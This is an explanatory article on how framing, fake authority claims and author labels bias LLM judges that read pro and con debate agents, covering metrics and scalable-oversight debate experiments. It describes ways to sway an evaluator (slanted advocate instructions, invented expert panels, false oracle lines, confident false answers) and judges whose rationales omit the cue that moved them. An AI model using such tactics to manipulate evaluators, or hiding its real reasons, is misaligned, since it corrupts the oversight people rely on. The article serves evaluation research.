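# How framing and false authority bias LLM judges that hear pro and con agents

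## How a judge with pro and con agents works

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades or ranks text, usually answers from other language models. Developers use one when human graders would cost too much or take too long, for example to compare two models or to produce preference data for training the next one. Researchers still measure these judges against human verdicts, although human graders don't always agree with each other. *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used 80 questions on which a single human annotator matched the majority verdict of three 71.7% of the time on average.

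In some systems, the judge reads a debate before it decides. A pro agent, itself a language model, argues for a candidate answer, and a con agent argues against it. The opposing arguments are meant to expose errors that one model reading alone would miss. But they also add a good deal of text for the judge to read, and changing that text can change the verdict even if the answer stays the same. For example, someone could tell one agent to argue more forcefully or have it cite an expert who does not exist.

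### Scoring one answer and comparing two

In the simplest arrangement, the judge receives one candidate answer and a criterion, and returns a score. A common test set is SummEval, which contains 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles, with human ratings from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Researchers measure how well the judge's scores track the human ones, often using Spearman's correlation, which compares the two rank orders (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none).

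Alternatively, the judge can compare two answers to the same question and decide which is better. The usual measures for this setup are accuracy (the share of verdicts that match the human preference) and Cohen's kappa, which corrects that share for chance agreement. Comparison also merges the pro and con roles, because an agent that argues for Answer 1 is arguing against Answer 2.

LLM judges have known biases even without debate. They can favor an answer because of its place in the prompt (position bias), because it is longer (verbosity bias), or because it comes from their own model or model family (self-preference bias). As an example of position bias, when Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2026) swapped the order of the answers in *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, a single GPT-4-Turbo judge without a persona gave the same verdict both times in only 81.7% of cases.

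### One question, two answers

In a simple example from Chan and colleagues, the question is "What are the most effective ways to deal with stress?" Answer 1 lists seven measures, including exercise, sleep and time management, in a line or so each. Answer 2 opens with a sentence on the causes of stress, then lists eight measures at slightly greater length, including progressive muscle relaxation and aromatherapy. Human annotators rated the two answers equal. Since neither answer is clearly better, the pair is useful for seeing what else might sway a judge.

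Suppose the pair now goes through D3, whose prompts Harrasse and colleagues publish in full.

1. **Instructions.** Each answer gets an advocate. The prompt tells it that it is a "fierce advocate" for its answer, names the opponent's answer, and lists what to address: relevance, accuracy, depth, clarity, and logic and factuality. It also tells the advocate to use rhetoric and persuasion, and to stay under 100 words.
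2. **Arguments.** The advocate for Answer 1 might write that a person under stress needs a short list to act on, and that Answer 2 pads the same advice. The advocate for Answer 2 might write that its answer explains where stress comes from and offers more ways out. Neither may report that the answers are about as good as each other, even if the same model would conclude exactly that when asked alone.
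3. **Transcript.** The system removes the advocates' identities and puts the question, the answers and the arguments into one record.
4. **The judge's prompt.** The judge receives the record and scores each side from 1 to 20 on six criteria, with reasons and some feedback for the advocates.
5. **Verdict.** The judge adds up the scores, and the prompt gives 95 to 87 as a sample result. Five jurors, each a language model with a persona such as a retired ethics professor or a social worker, then read the record and vote. The majority decides, and the judge's total breaks a tie.

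One of the six criteria in those prompts is effectiveness in addressing the opponent's points. An answer about stress has no opponent, so this criterion can only measure the advocate. One version of the judge's prompt also includes a request for feedback that will lead to "more divergent scores in future rounds". People judged this pair a draw, so more divergent scores would make the verdict worse. The error would not show up in D3's data, because the format records a win for one answer and a loss for the other, with no entry for a draw.

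ChatEval handled the same pair differently, using three agents with no assigned position (a side an agent must defend whatever it would conclude by itself). One leaned towards Answer 2 for its detail, another pointed out that Answer 1 was easier to use, and after some discussion the system returned a tie, as the human annotators had. An agent with an assigned position could not have agreed to a tie, but this is one hand-picked case and isn't evidence that free discussion works better in general.

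### What the agents argue about

In D3, agents argue for the answers under one of two protocols. Under MORE, the parallel protocol, three advocates per answer each write a defence, another model call merges the three into one, and the judge compares the merged defences in a single round. Under SAMRE, each answer has one advocate, which revises its case after seeing the judge's feedback and the opponent's last argument. SAMRE runs for at most five rounds and stops early if the score gap settles or the token budget runs out. 58% of debates ended by round two.

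Harrasse and colleagues also offer a proof that parallel advocates help. They treat each defence's score as a random draw, assume that draws for the better answer tend to be higher, and argue that taking the best of several draws on each side widens the expected gap between the answers. If slanted instructions make the worse answer's defences score higher, the same reasoning implies a wider gap in the wrong direction. The conclusion can also fail when the assumption holds, because with enough tries the worse answer is likely to get a convincing defence too. Suppose each defence scores 1 if it convinces the judge and 0 if it does not, and the probability of convincing the judge is 0.9 for the better answer and 0.5 for the worse one. With one advocate each, the expected gap is 0.4. With the best of three, the expected scores are 0.999 and 0.875, so the gap shrinks to 0.124.

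In both *DEBATE* and *CourtEval*, agents argue over a score. *DEBATE* (Kim, Kim and Yoon, 2024) uses a Scorer that grades one text, a Critic that plays devil's advocate against the grade, and a Commander that carries messages between them and serves as their memory. The Scorer may revise its grade after each criticism. The exchange ends when the Critic reports no issues or the round limit is reached, and the Scorer's last grade becomes the final one.

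DEBATE has a con agent and no pro agent, so the Scorer only receives arguments that its grade is wrong. *CourtEval* (Kumar, Nargund and Sridhar, 2025) includes a pro agent, the Defender. The Grader gives a score, the Critic attacks it, the Defender attacks the criticism, and the Grader decides again. The survey *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) describes the Defender as arguing for the original output, but its role prompt tells it to respond to the Critic's feedback. This difference matters when the grade is low, because defending the grade then means arguing against the text. In one *CourtEval* example, the Grader gave a summary 3 for coherence where people had given 2. The Critic proposed 1, the Defender called that too harsh and proposed 2, and the Grader adopted the Defender's score. In another, the Defender argued for keeping a 3 that was again too high, and the Grader sided with the Critic.

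*MADRAG* (Keramati, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a third arrangement to grade student essays on one trait at a time, such as ideas or organization. An Advocate describes only strengths, a Skeptic replies with only weaknesses, and neither may propose a score. A judge then weighs the two and gives the score. The judge also sees essays that human raters have already scored, ideally one for each point on the scale. It also receives a confidence value for each agent, which is the probability the model gave to the first token, or word fragment, of that agent's message.

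A judge that trusts that confidence value is relying on weak evidence of reasoning quality, and the evidence is weaker for the Skeptic's criticism than for the Advocate's praise. In *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) tested many such signals in a similar system, whose final scorer they call a synthesizer. They compared each signal with a second model's ratings of the agents' reasoning. Even the best signals correlated with overall quality at only 0.32 to 0.38 for the Advocate and about 0.2 for the Skeptic.

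ChatEval is the loosest of these designs. Its agents have personas but no assigned sides, and they speak in turn. The system has no separate judge, so it takes a majority vote for comparisons and an average for scores.

### The gains their authors report

All of these systems beat a simpler judge in the tests in their own papers. The table gives one comparison for each, with the same model in both columns. G-Eval is a single judge that works through written evaluation steps before it scores. ZS-LLM is a single model that scores the essay directly from a prompt. Quadratic weighted kappa, the measure for essays, penalizes large errors more than small ones.

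| Design | Test set | Model | Measure | Simpler judge | With agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatEval | FairEval, 80 questions | GPT-4 | Accuracy | 61.3% (single agent) | 63.8% |
| DEBATE | SummEval | GPT-4 | Spearman | 0.533 (G-Eval) | 0.597 |
| CourtEval | SummEval | GPT-4o | Spearman | 0.517 (G-Eval) | 0.621 |
| D3, parallel (MORE) | MT-Bench | GPT-4-Turbo | Accuracy | 72.5% (single judge) | 85.1% |
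| D3, multi-round (SAMRE) | MT-Bench | GPT-4-Turbo | Accuracy | 72.5% (single judge) | 86.3% |
| MADRAG | ASAP set 7, "ideas" | GPT-3.5-turbo | Weighted kappa | 0.05 (ZS-LLM) | 0.45 |

ChatEval's 2.5-point accuracy gain with GPT-4 amounts to two questions out of 80. With the weaker ChatGPT, the gain was five questions, but it disappeared when Chan and colleagues gave every agent the same role description. Accuracy then fell back to 53.8%, the same as for a single agent.

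D3 reports the largest gains in accuracy, and they hold on two further test sets. The parallel protocol raised accuracy from 68.0% to 82.3% on AlignBench and from 70.3% to 83.9% on AUTO-J. But Harrasse and colleagues also tested the system's components on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn conversations, and their results suggest that the arguments add little. One juror without a persona scored 72.5%, the same as the plain single judge. Five such jurors scored 81.3%, and giving them personas raised the score to 85.1%. Those two steps account for the whole 12.6-point gain, most of which seems to come from asking five times and taking a vote. With the open model Llama-3-70B in every role, the parallel protocol reached 73.9%, against 68.3% for a single judge and 73.1% for ChatEval.

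MADRAG's gain has a similar complication, because its judge is given scored essays that the ZS-LLM baseline lacked. Keramati and colleagues credit those samples with the improvement in calibration and the debate with better reasoning on higher-level traits. The system did poorly with every model on conventions such as spelling and grammar, with a weighted kappa of 0.16 to 0.28 on set 7, compared with 0.62 for a conventional trained scorer.

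CourtEval shows most clearly what one more agent adds, because it also reports results for DEBATE with the same model. The score on SummEval is 0.621 with the Defender and 0.592 without it. Kumar and colleagues put the running time of four rounds of CourtEval at about twelve times that of a single judge.

The newest judge model in any of these studies is GPT-5, from 2025, and most of the figures come from older ones.

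### Assessing and winning

An agent can be told to assess whether something is good or to argue that it is. In the stress example, an agent told to assess could call the answers equal, but D3's advocate could not. DEBATE's Critic is somewhere between the two, because it is told to check whether the score is accurate and object if it is not, but also to "criticize the score as much as possible".

Kim and colleagues tested how much the devil's advocate role matters by replacing it with a neutral critic and keeping the rest of DEBATE's structure. With GPT-4 on SummEval, the neutral version's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.507, below the single-judge G-Eval, while the devil's advocate version reached 0.597. The harsher the critic was, the more closely the scores matched human ratings. Kumar and colleagues suggest a reason. They found that in ChatEval, once one agent had given a wrong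 score with a convincing explanation, the others tended to agree with it, and an agent that has to object interrupts this pattern.

Kim and colleagues' result supports assigning positions to agents, at least for scoring summaries. Whether assigned positions improve accuracy more widely is a separate question. The result also shows that scores can change when only the critic's role changes and the texts stay the same. The scores moved towards the human ratings in this case, but nothing in the mechanism guarantees that direction.

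### Where a slanted input can enter

**The agents' instructions** are the most direct way to bias the judge. Someone could tell the advocate for Answer 1 to be fierce and the advocate for Answer 2 to be fair and admit weaknesses. The judge would then read one confident case and one hedged case for two answers that people rated equal. It might not see the instructions, so it may have no way to correct for the difference.

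**Claims about outside authority** can reach the judge through the advocates' arguments or through its own prompt. The advocate for Answer 2 could write that a panel of clinical psychologists had endorsed its list, or whoever writes the prompt could add a line above the transcript saying that an oracle, a source that supposedly knows the right answer, had already picked it. D3 is vulnerable because its rubric scores each side on accuracy and "use of credible sources". Neither protocol includes a step to check that a source exists, so an advocate could earn the same points by citing an invented panel as by citing a real one.

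**Labels on the answers** identify their supposed authors to the judge. The benchmark behind the stress example compares replies from ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model, under the neutral names Assistant 1 and Assistant 2. If the labels were "flagship model" and "small model" instead, truthfully or not, the judge would have a reason to prefer one list of stress tips before reading either. D3 hides which advocate wrote which argument, but its published prompts contain no instruction to remove claims about an answer's author from an advocate's defence of that answer.

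## How to measure whether a cue moved the verdict

Suppose a judge prefers Answer 1 in the stress example, then switches to Answer 2 after someone labels Answer 2 as the work of a flagship model. The label is a cue, which is added text whose effect on the verdict is under test. It may have caused the switch, but the judge might also have switched on a second run without the label, or reacted to the presence of an extra line rather than its claim. Distinguishing these explanations takes many pairs of answers and several versions of the prompt.

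### The basic experiment

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sets out the basic comparison, which is to run the judge, change one element of its prompt, run it again and compare the verdicts. The change must not affect whether the answers are correct. One test adds a fake book citation to an answer, which changes the text being judged. Another adds a line to the instructions claiming that 90% of people prefer one answer. The second test isolates the cue better because both answers stay word for word the same.

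Labeling only one answer draws attention to that answer, whatever the label claims. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) instead label both answers and then swap the labels. The prompt first attributes Response 1 to a human expert and Response 2 to an unknown source, then reverses the labels and keeps everything else the same.

Experimenters also need to swap the order of the answers, separately from the labels. Suppose a judge picks the first answer 60% of the time, and the experimenter always puts the expert label on that answer. The judge will appear to prefer experts by 10 points over chance even if the label has no effect. A balanced design shows the judge each pair four times, once for each combination of which answer comes first and which has the favorable label.

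Swapping labels doesn't show whether "expert" helped an answer or "unknown" hurt it. For that, the experiment needs a condition with no labels. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, compare such a blind condition with true labels, inverted labels and a placebo, which is a credible-looking badge that carries no information. They call a judge cue-invariant if, with the texts $X$ held fixed, the cue $C$ makes no difference to the distribution of its rankings $r$:

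$$P(r \mid X, C) = P(r \mid X)$$

The placebo is needed because almost any change of wording can move some verdicts. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two judges a pair of prompts that asked for the same decision in different words. The judge's majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

Debate makes it harder to hold everything else fixed. If the cue is in an advocate's instructions, the advocate writes new arguments, and the judge then reads a different transcript. To isolate the judge's reaction, an experimenter can save one transcript and edit only the line with the cue. Measuring the effect on the whole pipeline requires having the agents argue again in every condition, including the runs without a cue.

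### Flip rate and verdict shift rate

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs on which the judge's preferred answer changes between two conditions. The verdict shift rate (VSR) also takes the direction of the change into account:

$$\text{VSR} = P(\text{first answer wins} \mid \text{cue on first}) - P(\text{first answer wins} \mid \text{cue on second})$$

Suppose there are $n$ pairs and no ties. On $b$ of them the verdict follows the cue from one answer to the other, and on $c$ it moves the opposite way. Then

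$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{b+c}{n}, \qquad \text{VSR} = \frac{b-c}{n}$$

If 10 pairs in 100 follow the cue and 10 move against it, the flip rate is 20% and the VSR is zero.

Published figures don't always distinguish the flip rate from the difference in selection rates. *The Silent Judge* and its follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* by Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), both define VSR in the text as the share of verdicts that flip, but their tables report that difference instead. In one comparison in *The Silent Judge*, GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when it had the expert label and 44% when the rival had it. The reported VSR is 18 points, but with 100 pairs, the flip rate could be anything from 18% to 94%.

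### Shifts near the ceiling

A cue has little room to raise a selection rate that is already 95%. The shift in log-odds allows for this by comparing odds (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) on a logarithmic scale. With $p_1$ and $p_2$ as the two selection rates in the VSR formula, it is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

Percentage points and log-odds can rank effects differently. When Marioriyad and colleagues swapped "human" and "unknown" labels on factual answers in 2025, GPT-4o's selection rate moved from 47% to 54%. The same swap on short stories moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from 79% to 85%. GPT-4o shifted more in percentage points (7 against 6), but Gemini shifted more in log-odds (0.41 against 0.28). Both scales are equally correct. Percentage points show how many verdicts changed, while log-odds are better for comparing judges with different starting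 rates.

Log-odds can also be used in a regression that estimates several influences together. *Skewed Score* (2025) studies automated graders, including those that compare pairs of answers, using generalized linear models, a family that includes logistic regression. Such a model can give position, length and an expert label separate coefficients, so a preference for the first answer need not be mistaken for a preference for experts.

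Ties complicate all of these measures, because a cue can turn a win into a tie. Tapwal and colleagues therefore track three outcomes. Suppose a blind judge picks the label-favored answer 40% of the time, its rival 40%, and a tie 20%, and adding the labels changes this to 50%, 28% and 22%. The shift toward the favored answer is 10 points. Ties also gain 2 points, so the favored answer received 10 of the 12 points that moved, or 83%.

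### Harmful and helpful flips

A flip can also correct a mistake. To count errors separately from corrections, the experimenter needs answers of known quality. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, had this because their judges decided whether an AI agent had completed a task, and an automatic test could settle the question. Their harmful flip rate counts only verdicts that were right without the cue:

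$$\text{harmful flip rate} = \frac{\text{right without the cue, wrong with it}}{\text{right without the cue}}$$

The helpful flip rate is the share of verdicts wrong without the cue that the cue corrects. Suppose a judge is right on 150 of 200 items, and a cue turns 15 right verdicts wrong and 15 wrong verdicts right. Accuracy stays at 75%, so reporting only accuracy would hide the effect. The overall flip rate is 15% (30 of 200), the harmful rate is 10% (15 of 150) and the helpful rate is 30% (15 of 50).

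In Brown and colleagues' experiment, the cue always contradicted the judge's uncued verdict, so it was false whenever the judge had been right. The harmful flip rate, which reached 40%, measures how often a judge gives up a correct verdict when given a false cue. The number of errors that cues cause in ordinary use also depends on how often the cues are false.

Many answers have no verifiable quality, so a flipped verdict on them can only show instability. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) uses each judge's own verdict on the clean text as its baseline, partly because judges already lean different ways on that text. Accuracy is hard to use for the stress pair because people rated the two lists equal. *Judging the Judges* (2026) counts a verdict as correct only if it exactly matches the human label, so preferring either list would be wrong, and a flip between them would replace one error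 with another.

### How often verdicts change without a cue

Every flip rate needs a baseline from repeated runs with no cue. Yagubyan supplies one for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, two small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. Each judge compared the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 questions, at the default temperature of 1.0 (temperature sets how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words). Yagubyan's flip rate is the share of the $N$ runs that disagree with the most common verdict:

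$$\text{FR} = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A, n_B, n_{\text{tie}})}{N}$$

The average disagreement rate was 13.6%, but the medians were only 4% and 6% because a few questions produced most of the disagreement. Eight of the 29 questions had rates above 20% for each judge. One reached 56%, which is possible because there are three outcomes, and the most common verdict on that question, a tie, came up in 44% of the runs.

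Yagubyan randomized the order of the answers between runs, so the 13.6% includes order effects as well as random variation. The answers in each pair were also deliberately close in quality. At temperature 0, which removes sampling randomness, the averages fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

A cue experiment often compares one run with another, and two runs disagree more than 13.6% of the time. If a share $f$ of the runs on a question departs from the usual verdict, two runs will differ with probability $2f(1-f)$, or slightly more if the departures include both ties and losses. This formula gives an average of about 18% for either judge in Yagubyan's question-by-question results, so an experimenter who ran these judges once with a cue that has no effect and once without it should expect about that share of the verdicts to flip.

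In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each on identical input at temperature 0 through Google's cloud platform. The flip rate ranged from 0.13%, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one test set, to 9.7%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it was about 5% overall, but about 40% on the items where its verdict ever changed. Because the rates vary so much, a baseline from one judge is of little use for another. Some apparent flips may be errors in extracting the verdict. In an early trial, Ayyagari's software failed to extract a verdict from about 24% of Gemini's free-text replies, and a program that records such failures as ties will count flips that never happened. Ayyagari's main runs required a fixed output format.

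Random flips go toward the cue as often as against it, so they raise the flip rate but cancel out of the VSR on average. They also raise the harmful flip rate, because some verdicts that were right on one run will be wrong on the next. Brown and colleagues ran each condition three times, took the majority, and attributed any remaining change to the cue. That is slightly too strong, because if a judge is right on 70% of runs for an item, a majority of three will still be wrong 21.6% of the time. Yagubyan found that the majority needed 11 runs, on average, to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability. A more direct fix is to compare the uncued runs with a second uncued set and subtract the flips that appear there.

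### A repeatable judge can still be biased

A low baseline makes a cue's effect easier to detect, but it doesn't show that the judge is fair. A judge that always picks the first answer, or always picks the answer labeled "expert", is biased but perfectly repeatable.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found a version of this in an audit of 21 judges from nine providers, run in March and April 2026 at temperature 0. The audit produced about 541,000 judgments. It measured test-retest reliability (how well a judge agrees with itself on repeated runs, with 1 as perfect agreement) and position bias, the distance between the first slot's winning rate and an even split when every pair appears in both orders:

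$$\text{position bias} = \left| P(\text{first slot wins}) - 0.5 \right|$$

| Judge | Test-retest reliability | Position bias | Verdicts that change with order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% |

These figures are for MT-Bench. Qwen was the most repeatable judge in the audit and had the most position bias. On JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers, 36.7% of Qwen's verdicts changed with the order. Only Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash had both reliability above 0.95 and position bias above 0.10, so strong repeatability doesn't usually come with strong bias. The audit suppressed or limited the built-in reasoning of several models, and their results might differ with it on.

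Norman and colleagues also measured verbosity bias as the correlation between the verdict and the difference in the answers' lengths. Under the one rubric they used, it was below 0.011 for every judge. None of these tests included labels or claims of authority, so a judge could pass them all and still follow a cue.

### Whether the rationale mentions the cue

A judge's written explanation, or rationale, may give the cue as a reason for the verdict. The cue acknowledgment rate (CAR) measures how often this happens:

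$$\text{CAR} = \frac{\text{rationales that cite the cue as a reason}}{\text{all rationales}}$$

A judge that reports its reasons accurately can have a CAR below 100%, because the cue may decide only some of the verdicts. GPT-4o's verdicts shifted by 18 points between the expert and unknown labels, so at least 18 of the 100 pairs had a verdict that changed with the label. A judge that cited the label only where it was decisive would have a CAR of at least 18% in that comparison. A rate near zero would mean that the rationales omitted the label even where it had changed the verdict.

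CAR misses subtler changes in the rationale. For the pairs where inverted labels did not change the verdict, Tapwal and colleagues also measure how much the rationale changed. They convert each rationale into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compute $(1-\cos)/2$, where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. The result is 0 for identical rationales and 1 for the greatest possible difference.

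### A worked example with 200 pairs

Suppose a judge compares 200 pairs of answers. It chooses the first answer in 116 of them (58%) when the favorable cue is on that answer, and in 84 (42%) when the cue is on the other answer. The VSR is 16 points. The shift in log-odds is 0.65, so moving the cue to the first answer multiplies the odds that the judge chooses it by about 1.9.

If the two conditions had used separate sets of 200 pairs, the standard error would be

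$$\sqrt{\frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{200} + \frac{0.42 \times 0.58}{200}} \approx 0.049$$

and the 95% interval would be 16 points plus or minus about 10, or roughly 6 to 26. But the same pairs appear in both conditions. A clearly better answer tends to win both times, and this shared variation drops out when each pair is compared with itself. The standard error then depends on how many verdicts flipped:

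$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]}$$

All three rows below are consistent with 58% and 42%.

| Followed the cue | Moved against it | Flip rate | 95% interval for the VSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0 | 16% | 16 ± 5.1 points |
| 52 | 20 | 36% | 16 ± 8.0 points |
| 67 | 35 | 51% | 16 ± 9.6 points |

The last row is close to what unrelated verdicts would produce, so pairing gains almost nothing there. If a study publishes only the two percentages, readers cannot tell which row applies.

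McNemar's test, a standard test for paired outcomes, uses only the pairs that changed. Its statistic is $(|b-c|-1)^2/(b+c)$, where subtracting 1 is a small correction for counting in whole numbers. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and the middle row gives 13.3. *Judging the Judges* applies the test to right and wrong verdicts on 400 items and estimates that detecting a difference there takes roughly 40 to 50 changed outcomes.

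The test is much less likely to detect a small shift in a small sample. On the factual questions in *The Silent Judge*, GPT-4o chose the first answer 45% of the time when it was labeled "human" and the other was labeled "LLM", and 41% of the time when the labels were reversed. That is a net change of four pairs in 100. Even if no pair moved the other way, an exact version of the test gives a p-value of 0.125, so this comparison alone can't establish a preference.

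Running 20 pairs ten times each produces 200 verdicts, but they cover only 20 questions, so an interval that treats them as 200 independent cases will be too narrow. One remedy is to average the runs for each pair before computing the interval. Another is to resample whole pairs along with their runs, similar to the method Ayyagari uses to estimate the uncertainty in model rankings.

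## What happens when agents must argue a side

Assigning positions, as D3 does, gives each advocate a reason to look for the other side's errors, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. Most experiments on this approach use questions with a known right answer, so researchers can count how often the judge picks the wrong side.

### Why a falsehood should be harder to defend

The idea of having agents argue opposing sides comes from research on scalable oversight, which studies how people or weaker models can supervise a model that knows more than they do. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) traces it to a 2018 proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human or weaker model picks the winner. The proposal's central assumption is that telling the truth in a debate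 is easier than lying.

TruthfulQA, a test set built around common misconceptions, includes the question "Can sharks get cancer?" An advocate for "no" has to explain away every tumor found in a shark, while its opponent needs only one. The judge only has to see that a single real case settles the question, which requires no knowledge of marine biology.

Assigning agents to opposing sides works only if they are about equally skilled, since a much better debater might win with the false answer. The judge also needs a way to check the evidence, because either advocate can invent a study as easily as cite a real one. Finally, the judge has to tell a good argument from a merely persuasive one, because the advocate for the false answer can also sound confident and fluent.

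The argument also holds only if one answer is wrong. Neither list of stress tips contains a false claim for an advocate to expose, so a debate about them can only favor the side that argues better.

### One advocate or two

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model (the consultant) argues for one answer and the judge may question it. The experimenters assign the consultant the right answer in half the sessions and the wrong one in the other half, and the judge doesn't know which. Its accuracy is then

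$$\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\alpha_{\text{right}} + \alpha_{\text{wrong}}\right)$$

where $\alpha_{\text{right}}$ is the judge's accuracy when the consultant defends the right answer and $\alpha_{\text{wrong}}$ its accuracy when the consultant defends the wrong one. A judge that always believes the consultant scores 100% and 0%, so 50% overall. In a debate, the judge always hears someone argue for the right answer.

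Khan and colleagues compared debate and consultancy on reading comprehension questions. The debaters and consultants could read a science-fiction story, but the judges could not. Each question had one correct answer and one plausible wrong one. Debates ran for three rounds, and both formats had the same total limit of 900 words.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
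| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

GPT-4-Turbo, a 2023 model, was the strongest LLM judge. Under consultancy, the LLM judges were 54% accurate, little better than a judge that always accepts the consultant's answer.

Khan and colleagues also made the agents more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges then became more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy. The extra persuasiveness helped debaters arguing for the right answer more than their opponents, but it helped consultants more when they defended the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained on human feedback already argue well for correct answers, so they have more room to improve when arguing for incorrect ones.

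Unlike D3's advocates, the debaters in this experiment had a tool that compared every quotation with the story and marked it as verified or unverified. The judge had instructions to trust only verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without such a tool, an advocate for the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer was correct.

Even with verified quotations, the advocate for the right answer did not always persuade the judge. When people judged a debate wrongly, the most common reason was that this advocate had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations. Under consultancy, the usual reason was that the judge failed to get the key quotations out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a similar result from 2023, in which many human errors occurred because the consultant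 obscured the relevant evidence.

Assigning half the consultants a wrong answer may also make consultancy look worse than it would be in practice. If a model picks its own answer and is right 80% of the time, a judge can also be right 80% of the time by always believing it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) therefore uses open consultancy, in which the consultant defends an answer it produced itself, as its baseline.

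### Contested claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions, whereas a story gives the judge no reason to prefer either answer in advance. They used 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles, for example on how well homemade cloth masks work. Either one copy of GPT-4o argued that a claim was true and another that it was false, with source documents to cite, or a single copy argued for a side that was right half the time.

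The 68 human judges were split evenly between people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and people skeptical of those views. They gave a verdict before and after each exchange, over 448 sessions of each kind.

| Participants | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

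The difference between debate and consultancy was statistically significant for mainstream participants but not for skeptical ones.

Consultancy changed overall accuracy little because consultants who were wrong lowered it about as much as those who were right raised it. Accuracy, calculated by combining the session counts that Rahman and colleagues publish, rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant was right and fell from 61% to 37% when it was wrong. Mainstream participants abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

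After reading a debate, GPT-4o judged 69.8% of the claims correctly and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, judged 70.7% correctly, both close to the human result. Qwen was 19 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. When Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas that matched the human participants, its accuracy after a debate rose to 78.5% if the debaters could see the persona and 77.3% if they could not. Every type of LLM judge was more accurate after debate than after consultancy.

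But consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant is wrong half the time. A more useful baseline is the verdict the model would have given before reading any arguments.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared debate with consultancy using newer models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten little-known developments in science and technology, and neither had source material that the judge lacked. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate. It started so low partly because the experiment was designed so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the subject. With consultancy, human accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance.

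The results for LLM judges were mixed. Without any induced beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.85% to 90.40% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%. The drop was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068), so it may be noise. Even so, in most of their LLM settings, Carro and colleagues found no gain comparable to the one for human judges.

One possible reason is that a judge that is already right 85% of the time has far more correct verdicts to lose than errors to fix. If a debate corrects a third of the judge's errors but overturns a tenth of its correct verdicts, accuracy falls by 3.5 percentage points. A debate could therefore make a well-informed judge less accurate even if it helps an uninformed one.

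### A confident falsehood against a neutral truth

Khan and colleagues gave both debaters nearly identical instructions, but in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) deliberately gave the false answer the rhetorical advantage. The same model played every role.

1. **The true answer.** A neutral agent receives a question from TruthfulQA with its correct answer and explains the answer without trying to persuade.
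2. **The false answer.** Another agent receives one of the question's false answers and defends it forcefully and emotionally, with no admission of doubt. Both agents have the same word limit.
3. **The verdict.** The judge reads both texts in random order, chooses the one it considers correct, gives a one-sentence reason and rates its confidence from 1 to 5.
4. **A second measure of confidence.** The experimenters compare the probabilities that the judge model gives to "Answer A" and "Answer B" as its final words. The larger one, after scaling so that the two add up to 1, is the log-likelihood confidence.

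Agarwal and Khanna repeated this at ten word limits, from 30 to 300. Their basic measure is the persuasion override rate (POR), the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer. The confidence-weighted version counts a confident error more heavily than a hesitant one:

$$\text{CW-POR} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, c_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is 1 if the judge picked the false answer to question $i$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $c_i$ is the judge's rating divided by 5, multiplied by the log-likelihood confidence. A rating of 4 and a log-likelihood confidence of 0.92 give a weight of $0.8 \times 0.92 = 0.736$.

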